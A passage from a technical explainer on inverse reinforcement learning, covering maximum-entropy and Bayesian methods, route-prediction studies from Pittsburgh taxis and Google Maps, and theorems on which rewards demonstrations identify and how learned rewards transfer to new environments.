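4. **Update.** Multiply the visits by each state's features to get the expected counts, subtract these from the demonstrated counts, adjust the weights and start again.

In the three-route example with all rewards at zero, Z is 1 at B, 2 at the junction where routes 1 and 2 split, and 2 + 1 = 3 at A. A driver leaving A therefore takes the shared road with probability 2/3 and route 3 with probability 1/3.

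When actions have random outcomes, the exact calculation is usually intractable. Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour. Rawat and Rust point out that this approximation makes the modelled demonstrator seek risk. For example, a demonstrator might choose between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a gamble that pays 2 or 0 with equal chances. The backward pass gives the safe action a weight of e¹ = 2.7 and the gamble a weight of (e² + e⁰)/2 = 4.2, so the gamble has a 61% chance of being chosen even though both have the same expected reward.

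In 2010 Ziebart and others fixed this with maximum causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the demonstrator's choices and leaves out the environment's. The result is a "soft" version of the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s' | s, a) V(s')

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

The probability of an action is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), which resembles the Boltzmann-rational formula with β = 1. But that formula uses Q*, which is calculated as if the demonstrator will act perfectly after the current step, while the soft Q-value allows for noise in all later steps too. In the gamble above, both actions now have a probability of 50%.

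### Predicting taxi routes in Pittsburgh

The Pittsburgh taxi trips came from 25 Yellow Cab drivers, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments and 900,000 possible transitions between them. Ziebart and colleagues divided the data into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the others.

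Twenty-two features described each road's type, speed and number of lanes, and the turns between segments. The drivers' destinations varied, but Ziebart and colleagues assumed that the same weights applied to every trip. Each method had to predict the route of each test trip from its start and end. The table shows how often the prediction matched at least 90% of the driver's actual route by distance.

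| Method | Trips matched at the 90% level |
|---|---|
| Fastest route | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 46.56% |
| Action-based model, most likely route | 50.37% |
| Action-based model, best route under its weights | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 52.98% |

Maximum entropy did significantly better than every alternative. The action-based model also beat maximum margin planning, by about two thirds as much as maximum entropy did, so allowing for noise at all mattered more here than modeling it over whole paths. Even maximum entropy failed to match almost half of the trips at this level.

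A model that assigns probabilities to routes can also predict where a driver is going. For each possible destination, it divides the total weight of the routes there from the driver's current position by the total weight of the routes there from the start, then multiplies the result by how common the destination is. A driver who has gone west for several minutes is unlikely to be heading for a destination in the east, because that route would be very inefficient. Maximum margin planning gives no probabilities, so it cannot make this calculation.

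### Route preferences in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), by Barnes and colleagues, applied IRL to a much larger network, a road graph with 200 million states. They held back 10 million trips for validation. All the trips came from the same two weeks. They compared the learned reward with a hand-tuned one that penalised travel time and features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. Training the worldwide driving model took 1.4 GPU-years.

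The improvement of 16 to 24% mentioned earlier is in the share of trips whose predicted route matched the driver's exactly. For cars this share rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, and for mopeds and scooters it rose from about 45% to 56% in a test on nine metropolitan areas. Barnes and colleagues also used these nine areas to compare methods for car trips:

| Method | Linear reward | Best reward model |
|---|---|---|
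| Later version of maximum margin planning | 42.4% | 48.5% |
| Action-based model | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| Receding horizon inverse planning | 45.5% | 50.3% |

The new method, receding horizon inverse planning, assumes that people choose noisily for the next H steps and take the best route after that. With H = 0 it becomes maximum margin planning, with H = 1 the action-based model, and with no limit on H the maximum entropy model. It was most accurate with H = 10, and at that setting it trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may weigh many options nearby and make rougher guesses about the rest of the trip. The evidence for this is thin, because the three noisy methods differ in accuracy by less than half a percentage point and the paper counts differences as significant at p < 0.122, a looser standard than usual.

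The choice of reward model made a larger difference. The linear model used 3,900 parameters worldwide, while the largest had 360 million, including a separate reward for each road segment. These separate rewards partly corrected errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map data listed one road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large positive reward that offset the error. This improves the recommended routes, but Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some of the learned rewards do not reflect what travellers want.

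Because Google learned a reward instead of a policy, it can also compute the reward of every road segment once, store the results and use a fast route planner for any trip. A learned policy would have to run for every step of every requested route.

### Bayesian inference over rewards

The methods so far return one reward, even if the recordings fit several almost equally well. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed returning a probability distribution over rewards instead. The learner starts with a prior, P(R), which expresses what it considers plausible before seeing any demonstrations. Bayes' theorem then gives

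P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) × P(demonstrations | R)

The last factor is the product of the Boltzmann-rational probabilities of all recorded actions. The result of the whole calculation is called the posterior. Suppose the learner considers only four rewards in the corridor, gives each a prior of 25% and assumes β = 5. It first sees the demonstrator who hesitates at position 2, then nine recordings of a direct walk to position 4.

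| Reward | After the hesitant recording | After nine direct ones |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 5% | 73% |
| (0, 0.9, 0, 1) | 77% | 2% |
| (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) | 13% | 25% |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 4% | 0% |

The second reward is more probable at first because it makes staying at position 2 as good as moving on. But a demonstrator with that reward would hesitate there about half the time, so nine direct walks make it much less probable.

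Ramachandran and Amir also worked out how to act under this uncertainty. A fixed policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards, so averaging that return over the posterior gives the policy's return under the mean reward. The policy with the highest average return is therefore the optimal policy for the mean reward. After the hesitant recording, the mean reward in the corridor is about (0, 0.74, 0.09, 0.96). The optimal policy for this reward is to walk straight to position 4, although under the most probable single reward, stopping at position 2 would be equally good.

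The prior lets an analyst state assumptions about the reward explicitly. A Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, suits tasks where few states matter. Ramachandran and Amir proved that with this prior, when the optimal policy is fully known, the most probable reward is the one Ng and Russell's linear programme selects. The penalty λ in that programme therefore acts as a prior belief that most rewards are close to zero. For adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior that links the rewards of similar states, since whether a door is locked hardly matters once the player has the treasure.

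With more than a handful of possible rewards, calculating the posterior exactly is generally impossible, as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. Ramachandran and Amir's PolicyWalk algorithm draws samples from it:

1. Start with a random reward on a fine grid of possible rewards and find its optimal policy.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward at random and check whether the current policy is still optimal for it. If not, update the policy, which usually takes only a few steps.
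3. Move to the new reward if its posterior probability is higher. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
4. Repeat many times and average the rewards visited.

Ramachandran and Amir tested their Bayesian method on random decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states. They used two imperfect demonstrators, one that had not finished learning the task and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The method recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and the resulting policies lost less return.

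### Deciding when to stop and what to ask for

A learner can also use the posterior to judge whether it needs more demonstrations. Trinh and colleagues sample many rewards from the posterior and calculate how much the robot's current policy would lose under each, on a scale where an optimal policy loses 0 and a random one loses 1. If the loss is below a chosen limit for 95% of the rewards, with an allowance for sampling error, the robot reports that it has enough demonstrations. In grid worlds, Abbeel and Ng's bound would require over 1.6 million demonstrations for a limit of 0.1. In a 5-by-5 grid, the Bayesian estimate of the loss fell close to zero after five or six demonstrations.

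Trinh and colleagues also tried this with 11 people, who demonstrated actions in a grid world and a driving simulation. In the grid world, the robot needed demonstrations in only 22% of the states, even though 14% of the demonstrated actions were suboptimal. In the driving simulation, it needed them in only 25% of the states, although 8% of the actions were suboptimal. With two simpler stopping rules, it needed demonstrations in between 45% and 69% of the states. Participants gave the resulting policies higher average ratings, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant. In separate simulations, letting the robot choose the states reduced the number it needed by a further 13%.

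A learner can choose badly where to request demonstrations if it measures the wrong kind of uncertainty. An earlier rule from Kweon, Hwang and Park (2023) requests them wherever the demonstrator's actions are hardest to predict. In the corridor this would be position 4, where all actions have the same effect and a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator picks each with a probability of one third. The learner would request demonstrations there forever and learn nothing. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) shows this happening in a grid world with a "jail" that the agent cannot leave.

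Their own method estimates how much a demonstration from each starting state would reveal about whether the current policy makes costly mistakes. In the world with the jail, it found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 trials. In a 10-by-10 grid where each request returned a single action, a version that gave more weight to states the robot would visit often reached zero loss within 50 requests. An older rule based on the worst plausible loss did about as well in an 8-by-8 grid, so the advantage depends on the task.

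Bajgar and colleagues also proved the first guarantee of this kind for noisy demonstrators. It gives an upper bound on the expected number of requests needed for the policy to be within a chosen distance of optimal with a chosen probability. The bound is too loose for planning real data collection. For the four-position corridor with β = 5, a tolerance of 1 and 95% confidence, it is about 3.9 million requests.

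A learner can also choose the environment for the demonstration. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a learner 100 random mazes that shared the same rewards. It requested demonstrations in whichever maze would add the most information, using confidence regions around a single estimate instead of a posterior. After 20 demonstrations, it did as well across the mazes as a learner that had cycled through them and seen 100 demonstrations. It often picked mazes where walls blocked every goal. The demonstrator wandered evenly around these, which showed that none of the reachable squares was better than another. Like Bajgar and colleagues, they tested the method only on small simulated worlds with a known noise level.

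### Dynamic discrete choice

Economists developed a closely related approach, dynamic discrete choice, in the 1980s. It assumes instead that the person always chooses optimally, and that their choices look noisy because the analyst cannot observe all the reasons for them. In each state s, every action a has the reward r(s, a) plus a random amount ε(a) that only the person knows. The person picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a).

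If the hidden amounts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, the choice probabilities have a simple form:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/σ)

Here σ sets the size of the hidden amounts and corresponds to 1/β. The Q-values obey the same soft Bellman equation as in maximum causal entropy IRL. Rawat and Rust, who compare the two fields in detail, call the models nearly identical. Both fields estimate them by searching over rewards and calculating the best behaviour for each candidate. Some economists avoid repeating that calculation by estimating the choice probabilities directly from the data, which gives them the differences between Q-values. For example, if people in some state choose one action nine times as often as another, the first action's Q-value must be higher by σ log 9, or about 2.2σ.

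The two explanations have different consequences when someone uses the reward. Suppose the demonstrator in the corridor paused at position 2 to answer a phone call. An economist would count the call as a benefit to the demonstrator and would count a policy that prevented such pauses as a loss. Bayesian IRL treats the pause as a mistake that a robot trained on the reward should not repeat. The recorded actions alone do not show which explanation is right.

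Economists mainly use the estimated rewards to predict how people will respond to untried policies, as in the Danish study of car taxes. Rawat and Rust cite Todd and Wolpin (2006), who estimated a model from the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. But both fields rely on assumptions about rewards that are hard to check, because more recordings from the same environment cannot distinguish between rewards that produce the same choice probabilities.

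## Why many reward functions explain the same behaviour

Someone who always moves right in the corridor may want to reach position 4 or may just like moving right, and the recordings look the same in both cases. Theorists have worked out exactly which differences between rewards don't show up in behaviour. These differences depend on the assumed model of how the demonstrator chooses actions, and demonstrators who make mistakes reveal more than perfect ones.

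### Changes that behaviour does not reveal

The simplest change that doesn't affect behaviour is to add the same constant c to every reward, which raises the return of every policy by c/(1 − γ), or 10c in the corridor. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged, so a learner cannot infer the scale of the rewards from optimal behaviour. It can infer the scale from Boltzmann-rational behaviour, but only if it knows β.

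Potential shaping is less obvious. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and change the reward to

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The new reward depends on both where a step starts and where it ends. In the corridor, R = (0, 0, 0, 1) and the potential Φ = (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) rises towards the goal.

| Position | New reward: left | New reward: stay | New reward: right | Old V* | New V* |
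|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| 2 | −0.33 | −0.03 | 0.27 | 8.1 | 7.77 |
| 3 | −0.37 | −0.07 | 0.23 | 9 | 8.33 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 9 |

Each value falls by Φ(s). At position 3, the Q-values of left, stay and right fall from 7.29, 8.1 and 9 to 6.62, 7.43 and 8.33. All three drop by 2/3, so moving right is still best.

Klassen sets out the proof that this always works. It starts from the Bellman equation for the original reward, where E averages over the possible next states s':

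Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γ max over b of Q*(s', b)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s') inside the brackets:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max over b of (Q*(s', b) − Φ(s'))]

The first three terms in the brackets are the new reward, so Q* − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation for that reward. The equation has only one solution, so Q* − Φ is the new optimal Q-function. Subtracting Φ(s) changes the value of every action in state s by the same amount, so the best action does not change.

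The result extends to policies that are not optimal. Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the added rewards are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)), and so on. Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next step, which leaves only −Φ(s₀). Every policy's value from a given state s₀ therefore falls by the same amount, Φ(s₀), and the ranking of policies does not change. Potential shaping therefore avoids the problem of the corridor robot that paced back and forth to collect a bonus. With the rewards in the table, pacing between positions 2 and 3 forever gives a total of −1/3, the same as standing still at position 2.

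Adding a constant to the reward is a special case of potential shaping. If Φ is −10c at every position of the corridor, the formula adds 0.9 × (−10c) + 10c = c to the reward at every step.

Designers use potential shaping to give a learning program hints without changing its task. The ideal hint is Φ = V*, because the best action in each state then has an expected immediate reward of 0 and all the others have less, so the program need only look one step ahead. The same property makes it harder to infer a reward from demonstrations, since any such hints could be part of what the demonstrator wants. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from positive scaling, potential shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve optimal behaviour without further knowledge of the environment, though more changes preserve it in a single known environment.

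*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes another of these, S'-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the expected reward the same. Suppose the corridor floor is slippery, so that pressing "right" in position 3 takes the robot to position 4 only 80% of the time and otherwise leaves it in place. A reward of 1 for arriving and 0 for slipping has an expected value of 0.8, and so does a reward of 0.5 for arriving and 2 for slipping. If a demonstrator keeps pressing "right", we therefore can't tell from that behaviour whether they want to arrive or enjoy slipping.

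S'-redistribution also allows any change to the rewards of transitions that never happen. In the ordinary corridor, the demonstrator can't jump from position 1 to position 4, so the reward for that jump could be a million or minus a million and the demonstrator's behaviour would be the same. This matters when someone uses the reward in a different environment, where the jump may be possible.

### What noisy demonstrators reveal

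Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards produce the same Boltzmann-rational behaviour exactly when they differ by potential shaping and S'-redistribution. The same is true of maximum causal entropy behaviour. These theorems assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's exact action probabilities, the environment and the amount of noise.

For the Boltzmann-rational model, the reason is fairly simple. The logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities is β times the difference between their Q-values. If two rewards R₁ and R₂ give the same probabilities, all these differences must match, so within each state the two sets of Q-values can differ only by some common amount Φ(s):

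Q₂*(s, a) = Q₁*(s, a) − Φ(s)

An action's expected reward is its Q-value minus the discounted value of the next state. Therefore

E[R₂] = Q₁*(s, a) − Φ(s) − γE[V₁*(s') − Φ(s')] = E[R₁ + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)]

The expected rewards differ only by potential shaping, and any remaining difference is S'-redistribution.

Neither change affects the ranking of policies, so noisy behaviour determines the ranking of every policy in that environment. Skalse and Abate also show that two rewards rank all policies identically only if they differ only by some combination of these two changes and positive scaling.

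The table shows what a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 does at position 3 under several rewards. Moving right is optimal under all of them, but under the last one, all actions are optimal.

| Reward | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 11.4% | 25.6% | 63.0% |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) after potential shaping | 11.4% | 25.6% | 63.0% |
| (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) | 19.4% | 34.3% | 46.3% |
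| (0, 0, −1, 1) | 6.5% | 13.3% | 80.3% |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

A noisy demonstrator who dislikes position 3 rarely stays there, while one who likes it stays more often. An observer who saw only perfect behaviour could not tell the two apart. But potential shaping does not change even a noisy demonstrator's action probabilities.

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) work out how much of a reward remains unknown under maximum causal entropy when the reward depends on the state and action. The corridor has four positions and three actions, so such a reward consists of 12 numbers. The action probabilities in each position add up to 1, so they give only two independent numbers per position, or eight in total. That leaves four numbers undetermined, one for each position.

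These four numbers can be the demonstrator's values. Cao and colleagues prove that for any value function v at all, exactly one reward produces both v and the observed behaviour:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')]

Here λ sets the amount of noise. If v is zero everywhere, only the first term remains. Suppose λ is 1 and a demonstrator picks three actions 63%, 26% and 11% of the time. Immediate rewards of −0.46, −1.35 and −2.21 would explain these choices if the demonstrator ignored the future. But the demonstrator could equally well care mostly about where the actions lead. Cao and colleagues regard separating immediate rewards from preferences about the future as the basic difficulty of IRL.

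### What perfect demonstrators reveal

Optimal behaviour shows which actions are best but not by how much. Skalse and Abate show that the reward function can therefore be changed to produce any new value function ψ without changing the optimal policies. Each optimal action must have an expected reward of exactly ψ(s) − γE[ψ(s')], and every other action must have an expected reward below the formula's value for that action.

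For instance, with ψ = (5, 0, 7, 2) in the corridor, moving right from position 2 has a reward of 0 − 0.9 × 7 = −6.3. It is still the best action there if staying has a reward below 0 and moving left has one below −4.5. Potential shaping can also change the values freely, but it preserves the gaps between the actions' Q-values. With a perfect demonstrator, those gaps can be any size.

As a result, the optimal policy does not determine how the other policies rank. Consider two robots that start at position 1, one of which stops forever at position 2 and the other at position 3. Under the reward (0, 0, 0, 1), both have a return of 0. Under (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), the robot that stops at position 3 does better, with a return of 5.7 against 3. Under (0, 0, −1, 1), it does worse, with −8.1 against 0. All three rewards have the same optimal policy, so perfect demonstrations cannot show which robot did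 better. This matters in practice because training often ends before a robot finds the best policy, and the learned reward is then used to choose among imperfect ones.

Skalse and Abate prove that, for any environment with more than one state or more than two actions, some pairs of rewards have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently. With one state and two actions, the only thing to learn is which action is better, or whether they are equally good. In larger environments, the optimal policies occasionally still determine the full ranking. For example, if every action is optimal in every state, all policies are equally good.

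The result that optimal behaviour determines which policies are optimal assumes that the demonstrator shows every optimal action. Under that assumption, a demonstrator who moves only right in the first three positions cannot have a reward of zero everywhere, because all actions would then be optimal. The corridor inequalities also become strict, V₁ < V₂ < V₃ < V₄. If the demonstrator might show only one of several actions tied for best, the zero reward is possible again. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour then doesn't even determine which policies are optimal.

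Noisy demonstrators are more informative because how often they make each mistake shows how much reward it loses. At position 3 in the corridor, the first row of the table gives log(63.0/25.6) = 0.9, exactly the reward lost by staying for one step. However, the learner needs enough data to measure these frequencies, and this takes longer when the demonstrator is more reliable. With β = 5, the demonstrator moves left from position 2 only about once in 2,200 visits. If the learner's model of what causes the mistakes is wrong, its estimates of the lost reward will be wrong too.

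### Comparing two rewards

Comparing rewards number by number can be misleading because so many different rewards are equivalent. The corridor's original and shaped rewards look quite different but rank all policies identically. Rewards can also be almost the same numerically and rank all policies in opposite orders, as a very small reward and its negative do.

Skalse and Abate propose a family of distances, called STARC metrics, that avoid this problem. To compute one, first replace each reward with a standard version that removes the effects of potential shaping and S'-redistribution. One way is to choose a fixed policy π and calculate

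E[R(s, a, s') + γV^π(s') − V^π(s)]

using each reward's own values V^π. Then divide by the overall size of the result to remove the scale, and measure the distance between the two standardised rewards. In the corridor, if π is to move right, both the original and the shaped reward become −1.71, −0.9 and 0 for left, stay and right at position 3, and they match everywhere else too.

The distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies identically. A small distance limits how much a robot can lose on one reward by switching to a policy that the other ranks higher. If the distance is large, at least one such switch causes a large loss.

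### Narrowing the set

A learner can rule out more rewards by assuming more about them. Suppose it knows that the corridor's reward depends only on position. Potential shaping adds 0.9Φ(s') − Φ(s), which must then be the same for every action in a position. The robot can reach positions 1, 2 and 3 from position 2, and positions 2, 3 and 4 from position 3, so Φ must be equal in positions 1 to 4. Shaping can then only add a constant to the reward, so a demonstrator with a known amount of noise reveals everything else about it.

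Cao and colleagues give a general condition for recovering a state-based reward, up to a constant, from noisy behaviour when each move has only one possible outcome. Two states are linked if a robot could reach either of them in one step from the same starting state. The reward can be recovered if and only if these links connect all the states. They do not in a ring of four positions where the robot has to step left or right each time, because it always alternates between odd and even positions. Adding 1 to the reward of each odd position and subtracting 0.9 from the reward of each even position therefore has no effect on its choices.

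If the reward can also depend on the action, the learner needs more varied observations. Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors can be enough. Suppose the learner watches two noisy demonstrators in the corridor who have the same reward, one with γ = 0.9 and the other with γ = 0.5. A change to the reward stays hidden only if it is potential shaping for both, using some function Φ for the first and some function Ψ for the second:

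0.9Φ(s') − Φ(s) = 0.5Ψ(s') − Ψ(s)

For the action "stay", s' is the same as s, so −0.1Φ(s) = −0.5Ψ(s), and Ψ is one fifth of Φ. Substituting this into the equation for moving right gives 0.8Φ(s') = 0.8Φ(s). The potential must therefore be the same in neighbouring positions, so only a constant remains undetermined.

The shaped reward in the first table fails this test. With γ = 0.5 and β = 1, the predicted probability that the demonstrator moves right from position 3 is 53.5% under the shaped reward and 48.1% under the original. A perfect demonstrator would always move right under either reward, so its behaviour could not distinguish them.

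This method needs two demonstrators who want the same things but differ in patience, and the learner must know how patient each one is. Cao and colleagues also warn that the recovered reward may be sensitive to errors. If the discount factors were 0.9 and 0.89, the 0.8 in the last equation would become about 0.09, so small errors in the estimated probabilities would cause much larger ones in the reward.

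Two sufficiently different environments can replace the two discount factors, as long as the reward depends only on the state and action. In the corridor, swapping the effects of "left" and "right" is enough. Cao and colleagues do not consider rewards that also depend on the next state. For those rewards, changing the environment cannot reveal potential shaping, because it leaves behaviour the same in every environment with the same discount factor.

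A known deadline can help too. On the last step, a demonstrator's choices depend only on the immediate reward and any terminal reward. On earlier steps, they also depend on the later rewards that each move makes available. Cao and colleagues show that in many environments, these changes over time are enough to recover the reward function up to a constant, provided that the function stays the same throughout and the terminal reward is known. For a noisy demonstrator who starts at position 1 of the corridor, four steps are enough, but the learner must watch many such runs to estimate the action probabilities at each step.

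### Learning from repeated tasks

A perfect demonstrator can also precisely reveal a reward if the learner can vary the task. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) divide the reward into two parts in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. One is a hidden reward for each state that stays the same in every task, such as a driver's concern for courtesy and safety. The other is a known reward for the current task, such as parking the car. An agent that considers only the task reward might park but box in the neighbouring cars.

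Amin and colleagues prove that two hidden rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by a constant. They remove this ambiguity by setting the reward of one reference state to zero, then find the other rewards by binary search. In each state, the demonstrator can stay forever or move to the reference state and remain there. Staying shows that the state's hidden reward plus the task reward is at least zero, and leaving shows that the sum is at most zero.

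Suppose the hidden reward for some state is 0.3, and the learner knows only that it lies between −1 and 1. With a task reward of 0, the demonstrator stays, so the hidden reward is at least 0. With a task reward of −0.5, the demonstrator leaves, so the hidden reward is at most 0.5. With −0.25, the demonstrator stays, so the hidden reward is at least 0.25. Each task halves the range, and seven tasks are enough to find the reward to within 0.01. The learner can search for the rewards of all the states at once, so the number of tasks does not grow with the number of states. Perfect behaviour still shows only which option is better, but the hidden reward is now measured against a known amount, so the choices also reveal its scale, which behaviour in a single task would not.

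A learner usually can't choose its tasks so freely. In a second version of the problem, the tasks arrive in any order, and the learner proposes a policy for each one. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than a tolerance ε, the person demonstrates what to do. Amin and colleagues' algorithm handles this as follows:

1. Enclose all the rewards that are still possible in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one dimension for each unknown number.
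2. Act as if the reward at its centre were the true one.
3. After a mistake, use the demonstration to rule out half of the ellipsoid.
4. Enclose the remaining half in the smallest possible new ellipsoid and continue.

With d unknown numbers, the learner makes at most 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε) mistakes. The corridor has three unknowns once one position serves as the reference, so with ε set at an average reward of 0.1 per step, the limit is about 102 mistakes. The learner may never discover the full reward, because if the same task came up every day, it could simply copy the first demonstration. Amin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to d for any algorithm.

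### Choosing robustly from the feasible set

Often no further observations are available. Most methods then pick one reward from the feasible set and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this gives no indication of how wrong the result might be. They propose keeping the whole set and making the choice with the smallest worst-case loss:

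choose x to minimise [max over R in the feasible set of L(R, x)]

Here x is the learner's choice, such as a policy or a prediction, and L(R, x) is the loss from that choice if R is the true reward. The lowest worst-case loss that any choice can achieve measures how uninformative the demonstrations are for making that choice.

The corridor shows how much the informativeness of demonstrations depends on what they are used for. Suppose each position's reward is between 0 and 1, and the demonstrator is optimal. If the goal is a good policy for the same corridor, the learner can copy the demonstrator. Its worst-case loss over all feasible rewards is then 0, so the demonstrations are perfectly informative for this purpose.

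Suppose we want to know how much better it is to stop forever at position 3 than at position 2. For a robot that starts at position 1, the difference in return is 8.1(R₃ − R₂), which can be anything from −7.29 to 8.1 under the feasible rewards. Guessing the midpoint, about 0.4, minimises the largest possible error, but that error is still about 7.7. Without any demonstrations it would be 8.1, so the demonstrations barely help answer this question.

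Other kinds of feedback can shrink the feasible set, because the learner keeps only the rewards that fit all the feedback. If a person adds that stopping at position 3 is at least as good as stopping at position 2, the range becomes 0 to 8.1. The best answer is then the midpoint, 4.05, with an error of at most 4.05. This one comparison reduces the worst-case error far more than unlimited demonstrations do.

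If the learner has to output a reward, the robust choice is the centre of the smallest ball that contains the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli point out that this centre can lie outside the set. The robust choice may therefore be inconsistent with the feedback.

Lazzati and Metelli note that many imitation methods already make robust choices. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, for example, limits the loss for every possible set of weights. Lazzati and Metelli's own algorithm estimates how much better one policy is than another. It has guarantees on how much data and computation it needs, but they tested it only in a small illustrative experiment.

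Unlike Bayesian IRL, the robust approach doesn't require a prior, so a single far-fetched reward can determine the answer. In the corridor, the lower end of the range comes from the reward (0, 0.9, 0, 1). A Bayesian learner could give such a reward little weight, but a robust one has to treat it like any other.

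## New environments and wrong assumptions about the demonstrator

Ambiguity does little harm while the robot stays in the environment where the demonstrations took place. Problems arise when the environment changes, or when the learner's assumptions about how the demonstrator chooses actions are wrong.

### Reversed controls

If someone reverses the corridor robot's controls, it can still reach position 4 as long as it has learned R = (0, 0, 0, 1). But even unlimited demonstrations fit other rewards just as well, including this one after potential shaping. Suppose the learner's reward happens to be the true reward shaped by its own value function, Φ = V*. The reward for each action is then Q*(s, a) − V*(s), the amount that the action gains or loses compared with the best one:

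| Position | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.73 | −0.73 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.54 | −0.81 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.71 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the learner stores the table in this form, with one number for each position and action, and someone reverses the controls. Pressing "right" now moves the robot left but still has a reward of 0, the highest in the table. At position 3, pressing "left" would take the robot to the goal at position 4, but that action has a reward of −1.71, and no reward at position 4 offsets it. The robot therefore keeps pressing "right" and ends up at position 1, as a clone would. Starting from position 3, it earns a true return of 0 when it could have earned 9.

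The robot's choice depends on how the learner stores the reward. If the table listed positions and next positions instead, moving from 3 to 4 would have a reward of 0 whichever button caused the move, and the robot would press "left". Assuming that the reward depends only on position, as some adversarial methods do, also helps, because a robot that presses "left" then visits the same positions as the demonstrator and is therefore optimal under every feasible reward. Lazzati and Metelli include planning in a changed environment among the uses they consider, and their worst-case loss is zero in this case.

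### How badly transfer can fail

Skalse and Abate prove that no such guarantee exists if the reward can depend on the state, the action and the next state. The STARC distance they use has a maximum of 1, which means that two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. Their theorems cover optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy demonstrators:

- If the transition probabilities change in even one state, the worst-case distance in the new environment between two rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well is 1.
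- If the discount factor changes, the worst-case distance is also 1, unless the environment is trivial, meaning that actions never affect what happens next.

Both results hold for every behaviour the demonstrator might show, and however small the change is.

Skalse and Abate illustrate the first theorem with a slippery grid. Pressing "right" moves the agent straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability, and the other buttons work the same way. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each of the three rightward moves, while another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 when the agent presses "right". If each reward gives leftward moves the same values with the signs reversed, the two rewards have the same average for every button. If the floor stops being slippery, the agent moves only straight, and it should go right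 under the first reward and left under the second.

For the discount factor, suppose we add potential shaping to the corridor's true reward, with Φ = −1,000 at position 3 and 0 elsewhere. Entering position 3 from position 2 now gives a reward of −900, and leaving it gives 1,000 one step later. With γ = 0.9, the 1,000 is worth 900 on entry, so the two rewards cancel. With γ = 0.89, it is worth only 890, so passing through position 3 results in a net loss of 10, which is more than the 7.2 that the goal is worth from position 2. A robot that starts at position 1 or 2 and plans with γ = 0.89 therefore never reaches the goal.

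The theorems describe worst cases. They show that the feasible set contains a harmful reward, but not that a learner is likely to choose it. In the last example, rewards of about 1,000 have to cancel out in a task where the true reward is 1, and they must be even larger if the two discount factors are closer together. A learner biased toward small or simple rewards would avoid them. Skalse and Abate note that if the true reward is probably simple and the learner is biased toward simple rewards, the same analysis can be restricted to those rewards, and any guarantee then holds with high probability. The example with reversed controls is more worrying because the reward that fails there has no value above 1.71.

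### Guarantees from suitable training environments

Stronger assumptions make transfer guarantees possible. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) study noisy demonstrators whose rewards are limited in size and depend only on the state and action. They prove that a reward learned from one demonstrator works nearly as well in sufficiently similar environments. Their bound on the loss grows with the square of the largest difference between two allowed rewards, so the result is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorems, which put no limit on the size of the rewards.

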